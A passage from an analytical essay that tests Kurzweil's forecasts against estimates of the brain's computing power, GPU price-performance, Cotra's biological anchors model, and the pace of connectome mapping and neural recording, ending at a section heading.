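He assumed that the brain does most of its calculating in the connections, and he called the result "conservatively high". The main reason to agree with him is his figure of 200 calculations a second for each connection, which is close to the fastest rate at which a connection can work. The average neuron fires about once a second or less. His figure of 1,000 connections per neuron may be too low, though, since some estimates run to 10,000.

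### Other estimates of the brain's speed

The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, a part of the nervous system that engineers could already imitate. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec (1998) multiplied this by 100,000, the ratio of the brain's size to the retina's, and got 10^14 instructions per second. *Robot Predictions Evolution*, his account of his own forecasts, describes an earlier estimate of 10^13, which he got by scaling up by the number of neurons instead.

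Moravec checked his 1998 estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov at chess. Deep Blue had about a thirtieth of that power, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain was only a thirtieth as efficient at chess as at what it evolved to do. This is a weak check because nobody had measured that efficiency. The computing a task needs also depends heavily on the software: by 2009, a program on a mobile phone played at grandmaster level while examining far fewer positions per second than Deep Blue.

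The most thorough estimate comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compared four methods:

- Count the signals that cross synapses each second and multiply by the arithmetic needed to model each one. This gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second.
- Scale up from a part that machines can imitate, as Moravec did.
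- Use the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit, since physics fixes a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information.
- Infer computing from how much information the brain's parts exchange. He covered this only briefly.

He relied mostly on the first. He thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance of needing more than 10^21 at under 10%. The experts disagreed partly because some started with a simple model of the neuron and wanted evidence before adding detail, while others started with the full biology and wanted evidence before leaving any of it out.

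| Estimate | Method | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, earlier | Retina, scaled by neurons | 10^13 |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled by size | 10^14 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Connections at top speed | 2 × 10^16 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Matching the brain's functions | 10^16 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Copying one person's brain in detail | 10^19 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Mainly signals across synapses | 10^13 to 10^17 |
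| Kurzweil, 2024 | Likely maximum | 10^14 |

Kurzweil's latest estimate of the brain's computing power is 1/200 of his first, which makes it a much easier target for computers to reach. A fair test of his 2001 forecast has to use the estimate he gave then.

### A thousandfold error is ten doublings

Kurzweil wrote that an error of several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in his estimate would move his dates by only a few years. If the computing power needed to match the brain is a thousand times higher than he thought, computers need about ten more doublings to reach it, since ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024. The length of the delay depends on how long each doubling takes.

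| Doubling time | Delay if the target is 100 times higher | 1,000 times higher | 10,000 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7 years | 10 years | 13 years |
| 1.7 years | 11 years | 17 years | 23 years |
| 2.6 years | 17 years | 26 years | 35 years |

If computing power grew linearly from a small base, reaching a target a thousand times higher would take roughly a thousand times as long. Kurzweil is therefore right that large errors matter much less when growth is exponential. But Carlsmith's main range covers a factor of 10,000, which means 35 years of uncertainty at the slowest rate in the table. Many optimists and pessimists about AI differ by about that many years.

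### Checking the hardware forecast

Kurzweil fitted this formula to 20th-century computers:

cps per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Kurzweil's projection gives 2.5 × 10^9 calculations per second (cps) for $1,000 in 2000, 1.1 × 10^16 in 2023 and 1.1 × 10^17 in 2026. He concluded from it that $1,000 would buy the brain's 2 × 10^16 cps in 2023, although elsewhere in the essay he says personal computers would reach that level around 2020.

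He also wrote that his figures from 2000 onward assume the kind of arithmetic used in neural networks, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary arithmetic. Chips have moved in that direction by running neural networks with short, imprecise numbers, which need less circuitry. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, compared with about four billion for a 32-bit number.

NVIDIA's RTX 5080, a gaming graphics card, is a convenient test of the formula because it launched in 2025 at $999, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU price tracking 2026* (2026). The table compares NVIDIA's listed peak speeds for the card with the formula's figure for 2025, 5 × 10^16.

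| Number format | Operations per second | Shortfall against the formula | When the formula reached this speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 5.6 × 10^13 | 890 times | 2016 |
| 16-bit | 2.3 × 10^14 | 220 times | 2018 |
| 8-bit | 4.5 × 10^14 | 110 times | 2019 |
| 4-bit | 9.0 × 10^14 | 56 times | 2020 |

Even in the number format most favorable to Kurzweil, his forecast was about 56 times too high, so the hardware was five years late. If his curve for ordinary arithmetic should be 100 times lower, the card's 32-bit speed is still only one-ninth of the lowered forecast.

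Two further corrections roughly cancel out. Adjusted for inflation, Kurzweil's $1,000 was about $1,800 in 2025, which buys nearly twice as much computing power. But chipmakers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, and a brain connection's "calculation" is arguably one such pair, which would halve the chip's count.

The linear view does far worse on this measure. In 2001 Kurzweil reported that the computing power $1,000 could buy was growing by a million instructions per second every day. At that constant pace, the same money would have bought about 10^10 instructions per second in 2025. Even in its slowest format, the card is several thousand times faster. Growth since 2000 has been exponential, with a doubling time of about 1.4 years in 4-bit arithmetic and 1.7 years in 32-bit. The double exponential failed because it required the doubling time to keep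 shrinking, to about 11 months by 2025.

Data from professional AI chips are consistent with this. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, divided the performance of all the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them. From 2023 to 2025, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year, so it doubled every 1.7 years, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100% a year as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, which included the cost of the surrounding server, implies a doubling time of 2.6 years (Rahman 2024, *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*).

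If we start from the RTX 5080's 4-bit speed, $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 operations per second around 2032 at the faster of these rates and around 2037 at the slower. But consumer GPU prices rose in 2026 because AI data centers were buying up memory chips. The larger RTX 5090 launched at $1,999, but Digital Citizen's *GPU Prices Remain Under Pressure* (2026) reports a lowest US price of $3,899, so each dollar bought about half as much computing as at launch.

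Moravec (1998) predicted more accurately, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s. His target was 10^14 operations per second, which NVIDIA's RTX 3080 passed in 16-bit arithmetic in 2020, at a launch price of $699. Kurzweil's 2024 target is also 10^14, and by that measure $1,000 computers have matched the brain for years.

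### What matching hardware proves

Kurzweil called hardware with the brain's computing power "necessary but not sufficient" because a machine also needs the software of intelligence. He expected a supercomputer to reach the brain's capacity by 2010, and IBM's Sequoia did so in 2012. By 2020 Japan's Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, ran at around 4 × 10^17 operations per second, twenty times his estimate for the brain. Neither machine had software that could do a person's intellectual work, which confirms that the hardware isn't sufficient.

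It is doubtful whether AI needs hardware that matches the brain's computing power. Carlsmith points out that his methods show how much computing power would be enough, not the minimum needed, because the most efficient way to do a task may be nothing like the brain's.

Matching the brain also takes memory. Storing half a byte for each of the brain's 10^14 connections would take 50 terabytes. The RTX 5080 has 16 gigabytes, so it falls short by a factor of about 3,000 in memory, compared with 22 in speed. Carlsmith mentions that the scientist Eugene Izhikevich couldn't store all the connection strengths in his brain simulation and had to regenerate its anatomy at every time step.

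How much computing $1,000 buys matters less than it seems to, because AI companies spend billions. A single Blackwell Ultra chip, which NVIDIA (2025) rates at 1.5 × 10^16 operations per second in 4-bit arithmetic, nearly matches Kurzweil's estimate for the brain for roughly $40,000, and companies buy thousands of them. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the doubling time of the computing used to train leading language models at 5.2 months, compared with 1.7 years for performance per dollar. Most of the difference comes from using more chips and running them for longer. Kurzweil was too optimistic about what $1,000 would buy, but a forecast based on $1,000 computers would have underestimated how much computing AI developers now have.

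Software has improved too. *The Price of Progress* (Thompson, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Hardware performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, which explains only a small part of that decline.

### Biological anchors

A computer that can run a human-level AI may still be far too weak to train one. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that used about 10^10 operations to label a picture but a billion times as many to learn how. In 2020 his colleague Ajeya Cotra, at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, therefore asked when developers could afford to train an AI that would transform the economy. Her method had four steps:

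1. Use biology to guess how many operations the training would take. Each guess is an "anchor".
2. Combine the anchors into a weighted average, with more weight on the more plausible ones.
3. Forecast the largest affordable training run, from spending, the price of computing and the efficiency of algorithms.
4. Find the year in which the forecast reaches the requirement.

One anchor was the computing a brain does as a person grows up. At 10^15 operations per second, that comes to about 10^24 operations over thirty years. At the other extreme, Cotra estimated the computing done by every animal brain in evolutionary history, most of it by tiny worms. The anchors in between were based on training a neural network about as powerful as the brain, which would take more computing if the network had to learn tasks lasting weeks or years rather than seconds. The model's middle estimate for the arrival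 of transformative AI was the early 2050s.

Training runs have since passed the lowest of these figures. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, 500 times as many as a human upbringing by this reckoning, yet Grok 4 was not a human-level AI. This suggests that the lowest figure is not enough for human-level AI with the methods used, but it doesn't show which higher figure is right.

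In a 2021 essay, Yudkowsky rejected this approach, along with similar forecasts by Moravec and Kurzweil. He argued that brains and computers use resources so differently that matching one quantity is little help in predicting when AI will arrive. The brain runs on about 20 watts, for example, but nobody would have forecast human-level AI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He also expected new methods to make the old calculations irrelevant. *Bio Anchors*, which reproduces a 2022 discussion of the dispute, explains that he thought such discoveries would bring AI sooner than Cotra's model implied.

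The analogy with watts is a good objection to the idea that AI will arrive once computers match the brain's computing power. It is a weaker objection to Cotra's argument because, unlike watts alone, more computing power improves neural networks.

### Which numbers were wrong

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander revisited the forecast. He drew on a 2025 report card by John Crox that compared Epoch AI's measurements with the growth rates assumed by Cotra and by Davidson, who extended her model. "Effective" computing counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware.

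| Growth per year | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used in training | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective computing | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

The other two forecasts imply the figure of 2.8. A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at the forecast rate but less than 12 at the measured rate. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the error. Most of the rest came from longer training runs, which the model did not include. The forecasts of spending and chip prices were close.

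Cotra had based the algorithm figure mainly on one study of image recognition. In that study, the computing needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because nobody could yet measure and optimize for it directly. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this number than on any other major part of the model. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and the image test was an easy one.

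The corrected figure isn't settled either. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates for language models, which put the halving time at six to eight months. But MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated gains of 16 to 60 times a year. It tracked the least computing needed to reach a given level of ability, and it included improvements made after the main training run. The computing needed to match an existing model may fall much faster than the computing needed to surpass the best models.

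Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance of AI arriving as early as many forecasters now expect. Marius Hobbhahn, who later founded the safety lab Apollo Research, had warned that the model was overconfident because it used single values for key growth rates rather than ranges. A wider range for the rate of algorithmic progress alone would have made early dates much more likely in the model.

In Alexander's view, Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the forecast's error, but the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected hadn't appeared. He thinks more computing power and steadily better algorithms had been enough to beat the forecast. That is consistent with Yudkowsky's argument, since he expected AI before 2050 either because current methods would succeed quickly or because someone would find better ones.

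Crox also updated Davidson's model, which had predicted full automation of the economy around 2040. Using measured growth rates alone moved that date to late 2034. To reach about 2030, close to Kurzweil's 2029, Crox also had to cut the effective computing required for full automation from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32. The lower requirement is based on his estimate that the AI systems of 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research and development tasks, which he admits is hard to support with data.

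## How fast the brain is being mapped, and how forecasts of it have fared

Building a brain emulation requires a fast computer, a map of the brain's wiring, and recordings of living neurons to tune the model and check its behavior. Researchers' capacity to map wiring and record neurons has grown exponentially for decades, but it takes several years to double, and a human brain has about 86 billion neurons. If some of these trends continue, a complete map or recording is a century or more away, which is about what many of Kurzweil's critics expect.

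### How researchers map wiring and record activity

Researchers make a connectome from dead tissue. MICrONS, a project that mapped roughly a cubic millimeter of a mouse's visual cortex (the part of the brain that processes sight), shows how much work this takes. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, describe the steps:

1. A machine cut the tissue into 27,972 slices, each about 40 nanometers thick. This took 12 days, with people watching around the clock to stop the machine if it was about to lose several slices in a row.
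2. Five electron microscopes photographed the slices for about six months and produced two petabytes (two million gigabytes) of images.
3. Software stitched about 95 million images together, lined up the slices and traced each neuron from one slice to the next. It also marked 524 million synapses. In a test against human labels, 96% of the synapses it marked were real, and it found 89% of the real ones.
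4. People corrected the tracing, because software sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two neurons together. Neuroscientists call this proofreading.

Proofreading is the bottleneck. By September 2024, people and error-correcting programs had made more than a million edits but had proofread the axons of only 1,433 neurons. Axons are the long fibers that carry a neuron's signals to other cells, and proofreading one takes 100 to 1,000 edits. A full-time proofreader makes about 500 edits a week. The main part of the sample has about 84,000 separately traced neurons, so proofreading all their axons by hand would take roughly 300 to 3,000 person-years.

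Recording brain activity requires a living animal. Researchers can push a thin silicon probe into the brain to record the voltage changes when nearby neurons fire. Each recording site picks up signals from several neurons, often the same ones as neighboring sites, so researchers need software to work out which neuron produced each signal. Probes record the time of each firing to the millisecond, but only for a few thousand neurons at most.

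The main alternative is calcium imaging. Researchers alter an animal's genes so that its neurons glow when calcium flows into them, which happens when they fire, and film the glow through a microscope. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), this method has recorded up to a million neurons in a mouse's cortex at once, but at only two frames a second, which is too slow to separate individual firings. Before slicing the brain, the MICrONS team used calcium imaging to film about 76,000 neurons while the mouse watched video clips. They then matched many of these neurons to cells in the wiring map.

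### From a worm to a cubic millimeter of mouse

| Published | Tissue | Neurons | State of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Roundworm (*C. elegans*), nervous system | 302 | Complete |
| 2024 | Adult female fruit fly, brain | 139,255 | Complete |
| 2024 | Human cortex, about 1 mm³ | about 16,000 | 104 cells proofread at release |
| 2025 | Mouse cortex, about 1 mm³ | about 120,000 | 1,433 axons proofread |
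| 2025 | Adult male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | about 166,000 | Complete |

Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome* calls the male fly's map seamless because it covers the brain and nerve cord of a single animal. The neuroscientist Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images of the female fly's brain. In a 2018 pilot with those images, reconstructing a neuron took an average of 11.2 hours of human work. The finished map took 33 person-years of proofreading, about half an hour per neuron.

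The mouse sample has slightly fewer neurons than a fly's brain but about 25 times the volume. Mouse neurons are much larger, and many of their axons run out of the sample. Comparing neuron counts therefore understates how much harder mammal brains are to map.

A whole mouse brain has about 70 million neurons in roughly 450 cubic millimeters. *Scaling connectomics*, a 2023 report by the British research charity Wellcome, set out to plan a complete map. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, the report estimated that imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million, and that proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion.

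In autumn 2025 the largest projects still aimed to map only 10 cubic millimeters, a little over 2% of a mouse brain. A Harvard-led team planned to map that much of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, for $33 million. The team appears to have lost US government funding in early 2025, though the work seemed to be continuing. The Allen Institute, founded by the Paul Allen who proposed the complexity brake, leads another project, which is due to take five years. Mapping a whole mouse brain therefore remained a distant goal in late 2026. In October, The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reported that Bock was working to bring fast imaging to more areas of biology, which could help such projects later.

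Costs have fallen exponentially too. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the worm's connectome cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money, compared with about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. That means the cost halved every 5.3 years on average. A summary of their findings, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), shows the cost falling toward $1 by 2030, but it would have to halve every nine months to get there. At the historical rate, it would reach $1 around 2060.

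The faster rate is possible if software takes over most of the proofreading. New AI methods have cut some important tracing errors by a factor of ten or more. Zanichelli and colleagues report that this lowers the cost of proofreading to roughly the cost of imaging for samples of about a cubic millimeter. If the same held for a whole mouse brain, Wellcome's cost estimate would fall from more than $7 billion to about $400–600 million.

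A different method could also replace electron microscopes, as Kurzweil's theory predicts. In expansion microscopy, researchers swell the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can show its fine details. They can also give each neuron its own combination of proteins, a barcode that lets software match up broken pieces of the same neuron. In a small sample of mouse brain, barcodes made automatic tracing eight times as accurate. Nobody has yet shown that this works for a whole mammalian brain.

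### Exponential growth that takes a century

Between 1986 and 2024, the largest complete connectome grew from 302 neurons to a fly's 139,255, doubling every 4.3 years. A human brain has about 618,000 times as many neurons as the fly's, so mapping one would take about 19 more doublings. At the same pace, researchers would finish a mouse brain around 2063 and a human brain around 2107.

A linear extrapolation adds about 3,700 neurons a year, so mapping a human brain would take more than 23 million years. Brain mapping has clearly not been linear, but even the exponential forecast puts a human brain map about 80 years away. Kurzweil's argument that exponential growth turns centuries into decades works only if the doubling time is short enough for the number of neurons left to map.

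The date of 2107 is itself very uncertain, because it depends on two data points. An exponential curve can pass exactly through any two points, so the fit gives no indication of its own error. Other reasonable-looking pairs give very different dates:

| Points used | Doubling time | Whole human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (1986) and adult fly (2024) | 4.3 years | 2107 |
| The same neuron counts, but starting in 2005 | 2.1 years | 2065 |
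| 1 mm³ of mouse (2025) and 10 mm³ (2028, if on schedule) | 11 months | 2043 |
| Fly larva, 3,016 neurons (March 2023), and adult fly (October 2024) | 3.4 months | 2030 |

The fit could reasonably start in 2005. Clay Reid, one of the leaders of MICrONS, told the Allen Institute that he had begun about 20 years earlier, very soon after the first paper in what became the modern field. The longer fit therefore includes many years in which few people were trying to make larger maps. The fit from larva to adult covers too short a period, so it measures little more than the gap between two projects that happened to finish close together.

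Money also limits the faster trends. At the Harvard-led project's budget of $3.3 million per cubic millimeter, mapping a human brain would cost about $4 trillion. Costs would have to fall enormously for the maps to keep doubling in size every year.

### Recording more neurons at once

The trend in recording rests on much better data. *Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* (Musacchio, 2026) looks back at a 2011 paper by the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording. They collected 56 studies from about five decades and found that the number of neurons recorded at once had doubled every 7.4 ± 0.4 years. If this continued, they wrote, researchers could record about 1,000 neurons at once within 15 years.

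Stevenson and Kording's forecast was right, and if anything slightly cautious. Laboratories now routinely record hundreds to thousands of neurons with electrodes, and far more with imaging. But going from 1,000 neurons in 2026 to a whole human brain would take 26 more doublings, which at 7.4 years each would last until about 2220. Stevenson and Kording acknowledged that recording every neuron in a human brain sounded absurd, but pointed out that similar extrapolations in computing once had too.

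Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. Stevenson revised his own to six years. xcorr's *Accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021) fitted newer electrode data with a method that gives more weight to large numbers, and so to recent studies, and got 4.5 years. A double exponential fitted better, with a doubling time that had shrunk to 3.6 years by 2021. When Stevenson repeated the analysis with slightly different models, he got 4.5 to 5.6 years. The Stevenson Lab's running list of results, *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*, still gives about seven years.

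The table starts from 1,000 neurons in 2026 and holds each doubling time constant.

| Doubling time | Whole mouse brain | Whole human brain |
|---|---|---|
| 7.4 years | 2145 | 2221 |
| 6 years | 2123 | 2184 |
| 4.5 years | 2098 | 2145 |
| 3.6 years | 2084 | 2121 |

So the choice of statistical model moves the forecast date for mapping a human brain by a century, even though the data largely overlap. If the doubling time kept shrinking, as the double exponential implies, the dates would be earlier.

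Imaging has grown faster than electrode recording, and xcorr estimates that the number of neurons it can record doubles in slightly under two years. A whole mouse brain is only about six doublings from a million neurons. Urai, Doiron and colleagues (2021), in *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior*, extrapolated that reaching a whole mouse brain would take between two decades and a century.

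Physical limits may stop the trend before then. Brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can pick out single cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimeters of a mouse's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues see no current or easily foreseeable way to record all of a mouse's neurons at once. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons simultaneously, even in the worm, which has only 302. The best results are about half of the worm's neurons and about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain.

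Mapping has no comparable barrier, because researchers can take as long as they need to image dead tissue. They may therefore one day have a complete wiring diagram of a human brain but recordings of activity from only a small part of one. To build an emulation, they would have to infer how each neuron behaves from its structure and chemistry, which nobody can yet do reliably.

### Crick's impossible request

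Francis Crick, who discovered the structure of DNA with James Watson, later turned to neuroscience. In 1979 he wrote that it was no use asking for the impossible, such as the exact wiring diagram of a cubic millimeter of brain and the firing of all its neurons.

Bae and colleagues quote this remark at the start of their paper on MICrONS, which came out 46 years later. They did not fully meet Crick's request. Most of the axons still needed proofreading, so the wiring was not exact. The team recorded only excitatory neurons (those that make other neurons more likely to fire), in 14 separate sessions, and calcium imaging can't reliably show each firing. Still, the remaining work on the wiring mostly requires labor and better software. Crick was right about the methods of 1979 but wrong to treat the task as impossible. His mistake supports Kurzweil's complaint that scientists underestimate future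 instruments, although getting this close for one cubic millimeter took 46 years.

### Markram's ten years

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, Switzerland, was by contrast too optimistic. At a TED conference in July 2009, he said that it was possible to build a human brain within ten years, and that if he succeeded, he would send a hologram to talk to the audience.

Since 2005 Markram had been running the Blue Brain Project, which simulated rat cortex in great detail. In 2013 the European Union began funding his much larger Human Brain Project. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter in 2014 criticizing its narrow aims and its management, and the project then changed its leadership and moved toward building shared tools. It ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million. It had not simulated a human brain, but it had produced a detailed atlas of the human brain and an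 online platform for brain research, and had helped develop computers whose chips imitate neurons.

Blue Brain's largest recent model, which represents part of a rat's cortex, has 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. A human brain has about 20,000 times as many neurons. The team had no connectome to copy, so they placed realistic cell shapes in a virtual volume, connected cells whose branches came close together, and removed connections until synapse density matched measurements. The model's spontaneous activity resembled that of living tissue, but critics objected that its wiring is realistic only on average and that very different settings could produce similar activity.

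Other researchers have simulated networks as large as a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, which ran on about 14,000 graphics chips, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. Its builders estimated the wiring from brain scans in which each point is three millimeters wide, so a single point covers far more tissue than the whole MICrONS sample. Researchers have therefore matched the number of neurons Markram promised, a few years late, but a working copy of a human brain remains far off.

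### Kurzweil's scanners

In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that maps of every neuron and synapse in the human brain would be possible by the third decade of the century. He expected the most practical scanners to be nanobots, robots no larger than blood cells. Billions of them would travel through the brain's capillaries and transmit their data by radio. He called 2030 a conservative date for the nanobots.

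The date follows from his estimate that technology was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every decade. At that rate, a device one millimeter wide in 2001 would be about seven micrometers wide by 2030, roughly the size of a red blood cell. But a working nanobot also needs power, sensors and a radio that function at that size inside a living brain. Nobody has demonstrated a nanobot that can scan neurons this way, even in a mouse.

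Kurzweil also proposed slicing a dead brain and scanning it layer by layer, and said that only speed was lacking. Researchers now do essentially this, so he was right about the method, but he badly overestimated how quickly it would get faster. The largest human sample mapped so far is about 0.00007% of a brain. To finish a whole brain by the end of 2030, researchers would have to double the mapped volume about every ten weeks. An international X-ray project aims to scan a whole human brain, but at a resolution too coarse to show synapses.

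He also expected a scan of a human brain to yield thousands of trillions of bytes, but MICrONS produced two thousand trillion from a single cubic millimeter. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since he was counting the information extracted from the scan and the MICrONS figure is for raw images. But researchers have to take and process the images before they can extract that information, and a human brain would need at least a million times as many images as MICrONS took.

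Stevenson and Kording also made an exponential forecast, which succeeded. They measured the doubling time of the quantity they were predicting and looked only two doublings ahead. Kurzweil assumed that accelerating returns would speed up brain scanning "just as it did for the human genome scan", but genome sequencing had doubled every year and brain mapping had no such record. His maps will be decades late unless AI speeds up the work dramatically. The delay also makes his 2029 date for reverse engineering the brain very hard to meet, because his plan depended on detailed scans.

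### The 2008 roadmap

The philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a more careful forecast in 2008, in a roadmap for emulating whole brains. They estimated when $1 million would buy a computer fast enough to emulate a human brain at each of several levels of detail. The earliest dates were 2019 for a network of simple firing neurons, 2033 for a model of the electrical activity within each neuron, and 2111 for a model of individual molecules.

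The 2019 milestone required about 10^18 operations per second. Today $1 million buys about 25 of NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra chips, which together reach about 4 × 10^17 in 4-bit arithmetic. Even by that generous measure, the hardware is more than seven years late. Memory is much further behind, since the roadmap required about 10,000 terabytes and the 25 chips have about 7. Zanichelli and colleagues also find that memory and the connections between chips now limit large simulations more than computing speed does.

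Sandberg and Bostrom also expected researchers to work up from very small animals to small mammals and then humans. Computer models of the worm now reproduce some of its basic behaviors, and a model based on the fly's connectome correctly predicted the results of most experiments on feeding and grooming. But these models leave out much of the biology, including most of the chemical signals that change how neurons respond. Nobody has fully emulated the worm's 302 neurons, though their wiring diagram appeared forty years ago.

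## Whether more data about the brain brings understanding

David Linden, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins, would expect the slow progress on the worm. In a 2011 Boing Boing essay, which shares the title *The Singularity Is Far* with Aaronson's, he accepts that computers, microscopes and DNA sequencers improve exponentially, and agrees with Kurzweil that the mind resides entirely in the nervous system. But he thinks that Kurzweil confuses collecting data with gaining insight, and that understanding stays on a "stubbornly linear trajectory".

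Linden's main example is the human genome. Biologists learned useful things from the sequence, for example, that people have fewer genes than expected and regulate them in more complicated ways. But nobody could look at the sequence and see what makes humans unique, or how a fertilized egg becomes a baby. In Linden's view, the deeper discoveries came slowly, from small-scale science. One was that cells can silence genes by chemically modifying their DNA. His example from neuroscience is the Allen Brain Atlas, which shows where almost every gene is active in the mouse brain. He calls it a wonderful tool that has produced few "Eureka!" moments.

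Christof Koch, then chief scientific officer of the institute that made the atlas, was gloomier. In a 2013 review of a book by Kurzweil, quoted in Scientific American's *Neuroquotes of the Month...Maybe the Year*, he wrote that understanding of the brain grows "sublinearly". As evidence, he pointed to basic questions about the circuits of the cortex that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had raised in 1962 and that were still unanswered.

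These examples are good evidence that insight doesn't follow automatically from data. They are weaker evidence that insight grows linearly, because neither Linden nor Koch measured it. Data can also lead to advances only years later. AlphaFold 2, which appeared about ten years after Linden's essay, predicts a protein's structure partly by comparing related sequences from many species. Linden could fairly answer that AlphaFold predicts how proteins fold without explaining it.

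### Hanson's reply

On his blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson deferred to Linden's knowledge of the brain but asked him what percentage of the work is done and how fast the rest is going. If neuroscientists were 20% of the way and covered 5% per decade, he wrote, they would need another 160 years. Linden's essay contains neither number. Without them, "linear" doesn't imply a late date, since at 20% per decade the remaining work would take 40 years.

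A constant pace would make the wait much longer than in Hanson's example. Modern neuroscience began around 1890, when Santiago Ramón y Cajal was gathering evidence that the brain consists of separate cells. If researchers had covered 20% of the distance by 2011 without speeding up, the remaining 80% would take almost 500 years. Hanson's 5% per decade therefore implies that the field had already accelerated.

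Hanson also argued that Linden had picked the wrong goal. Linden writes about the mysteries of consciousness, perception and decision, but Hanson's view is that emulating a brain only requires good models of how a single cell's output and internal state change with its inputs. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Require Understanding*, makes the same argument and compares it to riding a bicycle without knowing the physics.

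This is a strong reply, because Linden aimed his essay at Kurzweil's forecast that people will upload their minds to computers by the late 2030s, and uploading requires much less understanding than Linden suggests. Linden's argument is stronger against Kurzweil's plan to get the software for AI from the brain.

But a model of a cell is also a form of understanding, and it is hard to build. Allen and Greaves compare the problem to simulating a bird's flight, which takes more than a complete diagram of its anatomy. According to the outline in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they think that researchers know little about how the brain's parts behave and that this knowledge isn't growing exponentially.

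### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves think writing the software for human-level AI requires a deep understanding of human cognition. They contrast a computer's memory, which consists of billions of identical transistors, with the brain, where evolution and experience have shaped each circuit separately. The closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find, so they need ever more specialized knowledge and have to keep revising what they thought they knew. Allen and Greaves call this the complexity brake. Kling, in *The Complexity Brake*, thinks the same happens in cancer research and macroeconomics.

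Allen and Greaves don't expect steady progress either. In a passage in *Existential risk from AI*, they describe slow laboratory work with "unpredictable flashes of insight", which fits neither a straight line nor an exponential. They also don't think the brake is permanent. In an extract in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they say the growth in complexity will end one day because the brain has a finite number of neurons.

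Counts of cell types support the linear view. Koch wrote in 2013 of hundreds of types of nerve cell, and ten years later a survey of the human brain sorted its cells into more than 3,000 types. But that is still only about one type for every 28 million neurons, so the brain could contain a lot of repetition.

In the reply excerpted in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), Kurzweil says it is "simply impossible" for every brain circuit to be unique, because the genome couldn't hold that much information. He thinks the cortex contains about a billion pattern-recognizing modules with highly repetitive connections. If so, researchers could study one module closely and then work out how the modules fit together.

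Kurzweil's figures for the cerebellum, which helps control movement, look doubtful. Myers, in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, quotes him as saying that the cerebellum repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times. But Purkinje cells, one of its main types, number only in the tens of millions, so most of the modules would lack one. Myers agrees that the cortex repeats similar elements, but objects that each cell also differs from its neighbors in shape and connections, and that a working brain depends on those differences.

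Koch tried to quantify the brain's complexity using Bell numbers, which count the ways to divide a set into groups. A set of three things can be divided in 5 ways, and a set of ten in 115,975. Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain* reports his estimate that working through the interactions among the visual cortex's 2 million neurons would take around 10 million years, even with Moore's law speeding up the work.

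The estimate is alarming only if researchers have to test every possible grouping. By the same calculation, a chip with 3,510 transistors would take thousands of years to understand, yet its designers understood it because they had built it out of modules. Koch accepts that modules would also make the brain manageable, but nobody knows how many the brain has or where one ends and the next begins.

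### Fifty million bytes

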